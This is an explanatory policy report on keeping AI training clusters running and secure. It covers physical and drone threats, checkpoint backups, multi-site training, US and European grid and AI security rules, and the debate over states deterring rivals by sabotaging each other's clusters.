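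The price of better protection is uncertain. American Security Project calls for at least $2 billion of additional spending on cyber and physical defenses for US data centers by 2030. It bases that figure on a real estate adviser's guide to construction costs, which is weak support for a national estimate. But $2 billion is less than a tenth of the estimated cost of the one site Epoch AI examined, so even a much larger program would be affordable.

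Drone detection warns a site of an approaching drone but doesn't stop it. A few minutes' warning might be enough to move people to shelter and save a checkpoint. But false alarms could interrupt training if each one led to a shutdown.

Underground buildings would offer better protection, and Ukraine and the UAE have both considered them. The main obstacle for AI sites is their size. According to Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, data centers have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet, while the original plan for the Stargate UAE campus covered ten square miles. That is almost 2,800 times the area, though buildings would occupy only part of the campus.

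Heat is another obstacle to putting chips underground, because a company still has to release it outdoors. If the chillers above ground stop working, the chips below have to shut down even if they are undamaged. Underground space is therefore more practical for stored checkpoints and a small amount of network equipment, which produce little heat.

Operators can also space buildings farther apart so that a fire or strike damages fewer of them. But Microsoft says signal delays now limit how well chips can work together, and it built a two-story data center partly to shorten the cables. The extra distance could therefore slow training, and it would also lengthen the perimeter to guard.

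### Copies are cheap to store

A full checkpoint contains the weights and other data that the training software needs to restart, so it can be several times larger than the weights alone. If a checkpoint is 20 terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, each copy costs $400 a month. Keeping one from every day of a 90-day run would cost $36,000 a month by the end, less than the cost of 15 minutes of the cluster's computing time.

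Guarding checkpoint copies costs much more than storing them, so it makes sense to keep only a few recent ones at one or two well-protected distant sites. Operators also have to practice restoring them, because an untested backup may not work.

To continue a training run without a long delay, a developer also needs a second site with enough chips, and the most practical way to have one is to use several sites from the start.

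### Can one training run use several sites?

Companies already spread training across sites to some extent. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* says the company trained that family of models on groups of 8,960 chips working in step across multiple data centers. Epoch AI describes these data centers as nearby buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as another model that one company trained at many locations.

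Longer distances are possible too. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Nvidia says training across data centers is becoming essential, but it also sells the chips and offers software for the purpose. Microsoft makes similar claims about its linked campuses, which are about 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*.

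Epoch AI modeled a 10-gigawatt training run divided among 23 US sites, which process separate parts of each batch of data. About every five seconds, the sites combine their results before starting the next batch. If combining them takes no more than a quarter of a second, a 100-day run takes at most five days longer.

Signals would take only 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Bandwidth is the harder problem, because the links would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI still estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

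Epoch AI's estimate may be optimistic. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft alone signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Those deals may cover much more than training traffic, so their value isn't directly comparable to the estimate. The estimate also leaves out the difficulty of getting permits in many states.

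### Why more sites can mean more interruptions

Epoch AI's design solves a power problem, but by itself it would make interruptions more frequent. All 23 sites have to finish before the next batch can begin. If each site is available 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, they are all available together for:

0.999²³ = 97.7 percent of the time

A training run spread across sites would be stopped for more than eight days a year if it needed every site online, compared with almost nine hours at a single site. Spreading a run improves its resilience only if the training software can continue when a site goes offline.

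*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Google that can do this. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. A central program, the synchronizer, regularly collects part of the model from the learners, combines their changes and sends the result back. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more data. If a learner fails, the synchronizer continues with the others, and the missing learner catches up when it returns.

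The method has worked across distant sites, but only on small models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the public announcement, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over fairly ordinary network links. Microsoft says large training jobs now involve trillions of parameters, so this model was at most about 1 percent of that size.

The evidence on failures comes from simulation. Douillard, Rush and colleagues assumed 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. The table shows how much of the cluster's time went into useful training.

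| Training method | Useful time, 1.2 million simulated chips |
|---|---|
| Conventional, stops for every failure | 27% |
| Conventional, continues on fewer chips | 58% |
| Eight separate learners | 88% |

Douillard's announcement compares 88 percent with 27 percent. Comparing it with 58 percent is fairer, since Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 using software that continues on fewer chips.

The simulated chips also fail unusually often. Meta's Llama 3 run had one unexpected stop for every five to six years of chip time. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 210,000 of the simulated ones. In the simulations with 150,000 and 300,000 chips, the advantage of separate learners was 10 to 16 percentage points instead of 30. That is still a large gain, and the models trained this way scored about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones.

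These simulations cover scattered chip failures rather than the loss of a whole site. If the cluster of 100,000 chips were divided equally among four sites and one closed for six months, the company would lose 108 million chip-hours, compared with 432 million if all the chips were at the closed site. If the site closed on the first day of a 90-day run, the other three could finish in about 120 days, provided the software worked as well with three sites as with four.

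The synchronizer has to survive as well. It needs only ordinary processors, so keeping a second copy of it elsewhere should be cheap.

### Are companies spreading out or concentrating?

Companies are planning both clusters that span several regions and very large single campuses. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centers and that Google, Cisco and Marvell, the last two of which sell networking equipment, are working on networks to connect data centers across regions. Meanwhile, OpenAI has leased the planned 10-gigawatt campus that Deutscher reported on.

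Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can find enough power, because a single campus is easier to run and suits any training method. It thinks they will split clusters of more than 10 gigawatts into sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

Companies that spread out to find power won't necessarily gain much protection, because building where electricity is available could put several sites on the same regional grid or pipeline. A laboratory that wants protection has to check which failures could affect several of its sites at once, just as it would check what could disable both of a site's grid connections, and it may have to accept a more expensive location.

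### More sites mean more places to guard

Spreading a training run across more sites reduces the damage from losing one of them but raises the risk that someone steals the model's weights. Each learner in Google's method has its own copy of the model, so a run with eight learners at eight sites puts the weights in eight places. As an illustration, if each site had a 1 percent chance per year of a successful theft, independent of the others, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be almost 8 percent.

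The links need protection too. The slowest connection in Google's test carried two gigabits per second, enough to transfer two terabytes of weights in a little over two hours. Encryption protects the data in transit, but the equipment at both ends has to be secure. The draft SL5 standard bans direct links between enclaves, which would rule out this kind of training.

A laboratory therefore has to decide whether a theft or an interruption would do more harm. A company whose model would be dangerous in the wrong hands might reasonably train at one very secure site, send encrypted checkpoints to a second, and accept that a disaster could stop its work for months. Spreading training across many sites makes more sense when an interruption would be worse. Using two to four large sites would be a compromise, since it provides much of the resilience with fewer places to guard.

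Spreading out also affects governments. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that it makes large training runs harder to detect and to shut down.

### How much secrecy is possible?

Satellites and public information both make it hard to keep a large site secret. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* shows 96 of the largest AI sites, using data that Epoch AI updated in November 2026. BloombergNEF compiled its list of on-site gas projects from permits, news reports and company announcements.

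Much of this information has to be public. Neighbors need to know about noise, water use and generator exhaust before officials approve a project. In a Gallup poll cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71 percent of US adults opposed AI data centers in their area, and secrecy would probably strengthen that opposition. Grid operators also need to know how large a site will be and how it behaves during a voltage dip, or they can't prepare for a sudden loss of demand.

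Operators can still keep sensitive details confidential. The public needs to know a site's total power demand and emissions but doesn't need its floor plans, guard schedules or protective equipment settings. A utility does need some of those settings. The operator can share them under a confidentiality agreement, but the utility then has to protect them too.

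## What do grid rules and laws require today?

As of early December 2026, no nationwide US rule requires data centers to stay connected to the grid during a voltage dip, and no general US law sets minimum physical security for the sites where companies train AI models. Binding grid rules are close, since NERC and PJM both have proposals before FERC, the federal energy regulator. Texas already has its own rules. Security law is further behind. The European Union requires AI companies to protect the equipment that holds their most capable models, while California mainly requires them to publish a security plan and follow it, as New York will from January.

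### From alerts to enforceable standards

NERC can quickly alert the industry to a new danger, but even its strongest alert can't force a company to change its equipment. It sent a Level 2 alert about large loads in September 2025 and published the results in March 2026 (McCurry, 2026, *Expert Panel on Large Load Tools and Efforts*). The results showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with computational loads, NERC's term for data centers, AI facilities and cryptocurrency mines.

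NERC responded on May 4, 2026, with a Level 3 alert, its highest level. The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven "essential actions". NERC sent it to the organizations that plan, own and operate the transmission grid. They had a week to acknowledge it and until August 3 to report what they were doing, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions. Data centers did not have to reply, because NERC had not yet registered them. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that NERC was still considering whether to register them.

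Besides collecting data and installing recorders, grid companies should study how much computational load an area can take before its voltage or frequency becomes unstable. They should test new sites with the computers running, if possible at voltages 10 percent above and below normal. They should also set up direct communication with each site so operators can give instructions in an emergency.

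In the action closest to a ride-through rule, NERC asks grid companies to make sure that ordinary faults don't cut off computational loads. Its definition excludes demand that customers disconnect themselves, though such disconnections were the main problem in Virginia. For those, NERC's alert only asks transmission owners to work with customers on better ride-through "where possible."

On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file reliability standards for computational loads by December 31, along with changes to its rules on who must register. NERC already planned to file by then, but FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains that the problem needed more certainty than a voluntary timeline could give. Six days after the order, about 3,870 megawatts of data center load left the grid in Virginia.

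Representatives of the industry vote on NERC's standards before its board can adopt them. Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) describes an August letter in which Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, asked company heads to help the standards pass on the first ballot. Comments and initial voting closed on September 18. Patel's *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026) reports that the standards passed their final ballot in October and that NERC filed its proposal with FERC in November.

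The standards still have no legal force. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) estimates that FERC will approve them in the first quarter of 2027. After that, either NERC, under FERC's oversight, or FERC itself can enforce them. Federal law allows penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day, so an approved standard would give data center owners a much stronger reason to act than an alert does.

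### Who would have to register

NERC's August proposal covers sites used mainly for computing that have a total load of at least 50 megawatts and receive power through equipment connected at 100 kilovolts or more. The April draft had lower thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported the August thresholds again after the October ballot.

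Brinckman, who works for the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, explains why NERC chose a minimum of 50 megawatts. NERC expects US data center load to reach about 79,500 megawatts by the end of 2027. The proposed thresholds would cover 86 percent of that load, and raising the minimum to 75 megawatts would reduce coverage to 80 percent.

The remaining 14 percent is about 11,300 megawatts, almost three times the load that disconnected from the grid in July 2026. It probably won't all disconnect at once, because it is spread across the country. But small sites can matter when they are close together. The load lost in the 2024 Virginia event averaged about 25 megawatts per connection. Some of those connections probably served the same campus, and NERC's proposal would count them together, but others may have belonged to sites too small to have to register.

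A site's owner and its operator would register separately. A laboratory that rents its computers would usually be neither, so at New Carlisle the duties would probably fall to Amazon rather than Anthropic. This makes sense for switches and batteries, which the owner controls, but works less well for power swings during training, which depend partly on the laboratory's software. An owner who needs the laboratory to limit those swings would have to require it in the lease.

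### What the first standards leave open

NERC (2026) posted three new draft standards in August, which *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarizes. The first would require grid planners to study a site's effects before it connects or makes a major change, and would require the owner to cooperate. The owner would also have to provide the settings that determine when the site disconnects and how it reconnects, say what the computers are for, and update this information at least every 13 months.

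The second standard would require a site to follow operating instructions from the grid operator and keep a working line of communication. The third would require recorders that capture how the site behaves during a fault, and a process for coordinating its protective settings.

These requirements are useful because coordinated settings might have prevented much of the 2024 loss in Virginia, and the recorders should help fill the gaps in the evidence on power swings. But the drafts set no minimum ride-through. An owner would have to report the voltage at which a site disconnects, and no standard would define an acceptable voltage.

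NERC deliberately left this out because it wanted to restrict the first phase to measures it could finish in 2026, and to exclude technical limits that were still changing or might need to differ by region. Meier, who works at ERCOT, reports that a second set of standards would cover minimum ride-through and how quickly a site must return to normal demand after a fault. It is still undecided how those standards will treat cooling equipment and how much time they will give sites that are already running or have signed connection agreements.

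FERC expects a plan for this second phase by March 1, 2027. Drafting, voting and federal approval will follow, so a nationwide ride-through rule is unlikely to bind anyone before late 2027, more than three years after the first big Virginia event. A separate security proposal has gone to another NERC working group.

### PJM's faster proposal

On November 16, 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve voltage and frequency ride-through requirements for computational loads of 50 megawatts or more, starting on January 16, 2027. New sites would have to show that they comply before they could connect and operate (PJM, 2026). Existing sites would have to comply within a year of the starting date or of beginning commercial operation, whichever is later.

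The start date is 61 days after the filing, probably because US law generally requires 60 days' notice before such a change takes effect. FERC can still reject the proposal, suspend it or ask for more information, which could delay it.

PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centers had followed them. This is plausible, though requirements limited to voltage dips would not have covered the second wave of disconnections, which followed a rise in voltage.

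The extra year leaves a real risk because most existing sites can keep their current settings until January 2028, even if FERC approves the proposal on time. PJM serves about 10 gigawatts of large computational load and expects up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030. It could reasonably have set an earlier deadline for sites that need only new settings.

PJM also wants to develop limits on how fast a site's demand may change, but the November filing does not include them. The proposal would therefore address sudden disconnections more than the swings in demand during a training run.

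### How Texas, the Midwest and Ireland compare

Texas set rules for large loads earlier. They apply from 75 megawatts, a threshold that state regulators approved in May 2025 and that Senate Bill 6 put into law the following month. Unlike NERC's proposal, the Texas rules have no minimum voltage and treat steel mills and data centers the same way. The law also lets ERCOT order large customers to reduce demand or switch to backup generators during a power shortage. Such an order can interrupt a training cluster even when nothing on the site or the local grid has failed.

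Texas also has a ride-through standard. The first facilities built to meet it are about to open, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026). Cooper argues that firm rules can protect the grid without slowing construction, though he runs ON.energy, which sells energy storage and could profit from such rules. Companies have been willing to build under the Texas standard, but it's not yet clear how well it works because the new facilities haven't been through a real fault.

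Meier reports that a NERC working group has recommended adopting the Texas standard's voltage requirements nationwide, with modifications. NERC's standards also apply in Texas, so sites there may have to follow both sets of rules.

MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, has proposed rules for loads above 50 megawatts. A site would count as a computational load if at least 25 megawatts of its demand came from computing equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). This definition would let MISO apply some requirements only to data centers. Its numeric threshold is also easier to check than NERC's test of whether a site is "primarily" for computing.

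Ireland has focused on having enough electricity. A policy adopted by the energy regulator, CRU, in December 2025 requires new data centers to provide generation or storage that can match their demand. This capacity helps during a shortage, but the policy doesn't stop a data center from switching to its own supply when the grid voltage dips. CRU has consulted separately on stricter ride-through rules.

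| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NERC's first standards for computational loads | Filed with FERC in November, approval expected in early 2027 |
| NERC's ride-through standard | Not yet written, plan due March 1, 2027 |
| PJM's ride-through requirements | Filed with FERC on November 16 |
| MISO's large load requirements | Proposed |
| Texas threshold of 75 megawatts | In force since 2025 |
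| Irish generation and storage requirement | Adopted in December 2025 |
| NERC's revised physical security standard | Filed with FERC on July 28 |

### Which substations must have physical protection?

The last rule in the table, CIP-014, concerns attacks on substations. FERC ordered this physical security standard after the 2013 attack at Metcalf, and it has been binding for years. It applies to the owners and operators of transmission equipment. It is meant to protect substations whose loss could destabilize or break apart a regional grid or start a spreading blackout, along with the control centers that operate those substations.

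A utility first studies what would happen if it lost each of its larger substations, and an independent organization checks the study. For each substation found to be critical, the utility then evaluates the threats, considering past attacks on similar sites and any intelligence warnings, and writes a security plan. NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), a draft of the revised standard, gives the utility 120 days after the check to do both. The plan also gets an outside review.

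Under the standard, the utility chooses measures that together deter, detect and delay attackers and help staff respond to them. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular wall, camera or number of guards. A plan can include measures that speed up recovery, such as spare transformers, but the standard doesn't require spares.

The revision began in December 2022, when FERC told NERC to review the standard. NERC found that utilities did their studies inconsistently and that some could not justify their choices. According to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), the new version requires documented methods, more thorough simulations and attention to substations near each other. NERC decided against extending the standard to more substations. Its board adopted the revision in June 2026, and the current version stays in force until FERC approves the new one.

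Most substations that serve a single data center probably fall outside CIP-014, partly because a data center company that builds its own substation usually isn't registered as a transmission owner. NERC's new registration categories would not change that. More importantly, the standard protects the grid, not individual customers. If losing a substation would stop a training cluster for a year but leave the regional grid stable, the standard doesn't require a security plan for that substation. The Moore County attack caused a long local blackout without destabilizing the wider grid, which is the kind of harm this test can leave out.

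The 2025 draft requires utilities to decide how much lost demand would be unacceptable. A utility's substation that supplied several gigawatts of data centers might therefore count as critical, because losing it would leave surplus power on the grid. The grid lost four gigawatts of demand in July 2026 without lasting trouble, which suggests that few substations would qualify for this reason today.

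### What critical infrastructure status adds

Governments call some services critical infrastructure because society depends on them. The label can bring legal duties, government help or both, and its meaning varies by jurisdiction.

Data centers are not among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that the United States recognizes. They fall mostly under the information technology and communications sectors, where the government shares threat information and offers advice but generally can't order owners to improve their physical security. Some owners have stricter duties because of their customers. For example, Congress told the Defense Department in its 2025 defense bill to develop physical and digital security requirements for the AI it buys. A company that doesn't sell to the military would not have to meet them.

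Britain declared data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave owners a government team to work with during emergencies and closer contact with the security agencies, but no new legal duties. The government proposed such duties in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. As introduced in November 2025, the bill required data centers of one megawatt or more, or ten megawatts or more if they serve only their owner, to manage risks and report serious incidents.

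The European Union has gone furthest. Its NIS2 directive requires data center providers to manage risks to their systems, including physical ones. More detailed EU rules cover backup for power and cooling, protection against fire and other hazards, and control over who enters. Providers must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident.

However, NIS2 doesn't treat a company's in-house data center as a data center service. An AI laboratory that owned a site and used it only for its own training might therefore be exempt from these duties, though a cloud company renting out the same building would have to meet them. Few of the largest clusters are in Europe anyway.

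### What AI laws require for model weights

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the most computationally demanding models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by outsiders and their own staff. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

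The company chooses its own level of protection. A lab that promised only enough security to stop criminals, about SL3 on RAND's scale, could comply fully even if a foreign government copied its weights. The fine is also small for a company of this size. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples uses $1 million worth of computing in about five hours.

SB 53's reporting rule also has a gap. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A company would not have to report a theft on those grounds if the thief copied a model and kept it secret, which is the kind of theft a state would most likely attempt.

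New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law, including the duty to publish a framework, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. As in California, the fine for a first violation is up to $1 million.

The EU's AI Act goes further and requires any company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure." This duty applies wherever the equipment is, including at American sites. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

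A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must name the attackers they intend to stop, including at least non-state outside groups and company insiders. For unreleased weights, the code calls for encryption, close control over every device that stores them, data center access only for people who need it, and regular inspections for unauthorized people and devices. These measures resemble RAND's SL3 measures. Companies can use other methods if they work equally well.

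The code also requires companies to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days, even if it has led to no further harm. This rule is better than California's because authorities need to know about a theft before anyone misuses the model.

Meta refused to sign the code, though it still has to comply with the Act. The Act may not cover a model that a laboratory never offers in Europe and uses only for internal research. The SL5 Task Force expects the most valuable future models to be used mainly this way.

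### Limits on stopping drones

An American owner facing a drone strike like those on Amazon and Yandex could legally do very little beyond watching the drone. US law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious federal crime. Private companies may not jam a drone's radio signals, and taking control of it could violate computer crime law. Owners can use cameras and radar to detect drones, but equipment that intercepts a drone's communications may break wiretapping law.

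Until December 2025, only certain federal agencies had the legal authority to stop a threatening drone. Congress then extended it to state and local police with federal training. A data center's guards still don't have it, so they have to call someone who does, and the drone may arrive long before the police.

There are good reasons for these limits. A falling drone can hurt people, and jamming can interfere with aircraft or emergency radios. Many drones near a data center will also belong to hobbyists, journalists or surveyors. Private companies would need a strong case for wider powers, and they don't have one yet in the United States, where nobody has documented a successful drone attack on a large data center.

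A law Congress passed in 2016 may eventually let owners of some critical sites ask the Federal Aviation Administration to restrict flights overhead. A restriction would make it easier to identify and prosecute careless pilots, but it would not stop someone willing to break the law.

### Security conditions on exported chips

The US government has more power over AI data centers abroad, because they need its permission to buy the most advanced chips. In 2024, the Commerce Department created a program that approved foreign data centers in advance. Applicants had to describe their physical and digital security. In November 2025, the department allowed large chip sales to companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia on the condition that the companies meet security and reporting requirements.

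The conditions are mainly meant to keep companies in countries such as China from buying the chips secondhand or using them remotely. They only partly protect model weights, because a site can account for every chip and still let a technician carrying a storage device near a machine. The detailed terms of such deals are usually confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well they cover physical access.

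A broader rule from January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights and set security standards for storing them overseas. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Stealing the weights is still a crime under trade secret law, but that law doesn't set security standards for companies.

The US government can make security a condition of building a cluster in Abu Dhabi, but it has no similar power over a company that buys the same chips for a site in Texas.

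### Which harms the rules cover

Grid rules protect the grid from data centers, and AI laws mostly address theft and misuse. Few of these rules deal with keeping a training cluster running after an attack. None requires a laboratory to store a checkpoint at a distant site, or the owner of a dedicated substation to have access to a spare transformer.

| Rule | Harm it covers | What it leaves out |
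|---|---|---|
| NERC's alerts | Unexpected disconnections and power swings | Any duty to act, and data centers themselves |
| NERC's first standards (awaiting approval) | Missing data, uncoordinated settings | Minimum ride-through, smaller sites, physical attacks |
| PJM's proposal (awaiting approval) | Disconnections during grid disturbances | Training swings, most existing sites until 2028 |
| Texas rules | Power shortages and disconnections | Physical attacks, theft |
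| Irish connection policy | Power shortages | Disconnections during voltage dips |
| CIP-014 | Attacks on substations critical to a regional grid | Most substations that serve one data center |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Outages and intrusions at data center providers | In-house data centers |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Theft of and tampering with unreleased weights | A minimum level of security, outages |
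| EU AI Act and code of practice | Theft and tampering, including through physical access | Possibly models used only internally, most outages |
| US drone law | Drone attacks, through police and federal agencies | Any power for owners to stop a drone |
| US chip export conditions | Diversion and misuse of chips abroad | Clusters in the United States |

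## Would it be safer if rival states could disable each other's clusters?

Some researchers argue that it would be safer, because a government that expected rivals to disable its clusters would be less likely to seek dominance through AI. Critics reply that nobody could reliably tell when a rival's bid for dominance had begun, and that acting on a guess could start a war. No government is publicly known to have tried this form of deterrence, so most of the evidence comes from reasoning, war games and comparison with nuclear weapons. The argument gives better reason to expect that states will consider sabotage than to rely on the threat of it to keep the peace.

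### Why states might threaten each other's clusters

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Those who think it would be safer if rival states could disable each other's clusters start from the claim that no great power would let a rival develop superintelligence alone. A rival that kept control of it might overpower everyone else, perhaps even by neutralizing their nuclear weapons, and if the rival lost control, the AI itself could endanger every country. Promises of good behavior would not help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that Russia would take no comfort from American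 assurances of peaceful use.

They also claim that rivals could act on this fear. Frontier training needs enormous sites that give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and most laboratories are poorly secured against states. Improving that security would take so much time and effort that a developer would fall behind its competitors.

A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from a bid for dominance, so it may decide not to make one. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack.

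Supporters writing in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* expect MAIM to become the default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers this possible, but says MAIM would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

Oscar Delaney has put numbers on the prediction. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened too, there would be a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

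0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = about 25 percent

These are personal judgments, and raising each to 80 percent would double the result. The result is also only the chance that the threat slows AI development. Delaney says that whether the threat makes the world safer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help researchers make AI safe, and whether a future shared with China is better than one the United States dominates.

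### What supporters ask of governments

Hendrycks and his coauthors say they are not advocating attacks. They expect states to consider sabotage anyway and want to make it less likely to cause a war.

They ask governments to agree on an escalation ladder, a series of responses that starts with limited measures and becomes more severe, so that a rival has several chances to back down. They also want governments to share enough information to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that serves ordinary customers.

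Supporters also want clusters built away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This could make a strike less likely to lead to a wider war, but it could also make a government more willing to order the strike. Supporters can accept that tradeoff because a threat deters only if the other side believes it. A remote cluster may still share power lines with nearby towns, so distance doesn't fully separate it from the public.

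Finally, they ask governments not to make clusters invulnerable. They compare this restraint to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles. Each side stayed vulnerable, so neither could expect to survive a war it started.

### Could a rival see a dangerous project in time?

Satellites can show how large a cluster is but not what its chips are computing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and buildings are an unreliable measure of AI progress, because it also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than competing American models.

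A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or see one where none exists. It might, for example, conclude that a rival buying chips for a national cloud service is racing to build superintelligence. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones if dangerous projects are rare. If 20 of 1,000 large projects were dangerous, and analysts recognized 90 percent of those but wrongly flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones, they would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

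Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. Those points are fair, but a mistaken assessment does more harm if a government has committed to acting on it.

Inspections may also be hard to get. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the plan for getting them circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. They could threaten something other than the dangerous project, but that would be closer to blackmail.

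### Would the damage last long enough to matter?

A developer can restart from a checkpoint after sabotage, much as it would after an outage. Abecassis therefore expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. In war games that Abecassis took part in or followed, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Abecassis acknowledges that this is a small sample.

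Whether a delay is long enough depends on the leader's head start. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Delaying the United States by six months could therefore let China catch up, which would prevent the United States from being the only country with superintelligence. If each side delayed the other equally, the gap would stay the same.

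In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that either country could do enough damage, arguing that without nuclear weapons, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. His objection is strong if the goal is to stop all of a country's AI work, but weaker if the goal is to interrupt a single frontier project, because few clusters can train the largest models. It would become stronger again if developers trained those models across many sites.

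Even if sabotage would work, threatening it might not persuade a rival to give up its AI program. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a country that gives up its program loses the same thing as one whose program is sabotaged. The threatened country might as well continue and hope to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should threaten a rival's work only when it uses especially risky methods, so the rival could continue its safer work. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until countries can check each other's compliance with an agreement, and don't claim that it would prevent superintelligence forever. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly finds it implausible that deterrence would stop progress permanently.

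### Can rivals agree on a limit?

A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, but AI systems improve in many small steps. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a country could approach superintelligence so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. Abecassis thinks superintelligence could follow too quickly for rivals to respond. The line is also blurry because AI systems can take over research gradually.

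Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a vague limit can still deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US grid.

That restraint may have other causes, such as the difficulty of coordinating such a large attack. Ambiguity also works best when countries have little reason to go near the forbidden act. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to automate as much research as they can, so they would constantly test the limit.

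Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Other countries could monitor either more easily than a model's abilities. But the limit would block many harmless projects and delay the benefits of advanced AI, so it would be much closer to a general halt than to a ban on seeking dominance.

### Would a strike start a war?

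Wildeford and Delaney think fear of escalation could make the threat of sabotage hard to believe. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague limits with an example that supports this objection. If an unclear nuclear threat has protected the US grid from cyberattack, it might also protect American clusters, which would make MAIM much weaker.

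If the threat were believable, a government that expected an attack on its clusters might attack first. Rehman and his colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia.

The escalation ladder is meant to reduce this risk by giving warnings before serious damage occurs. Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence doesn't require the victim to know who was responsible, since the risk of losing a project is discouraging either way. But a warning works only if the other side recognizes it. Large training runs often stop for ordinary reasons, so a laboratory could mistake a deliberate warning for a fault, or blame a rival for an accident.

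### What the 2026 strikes add

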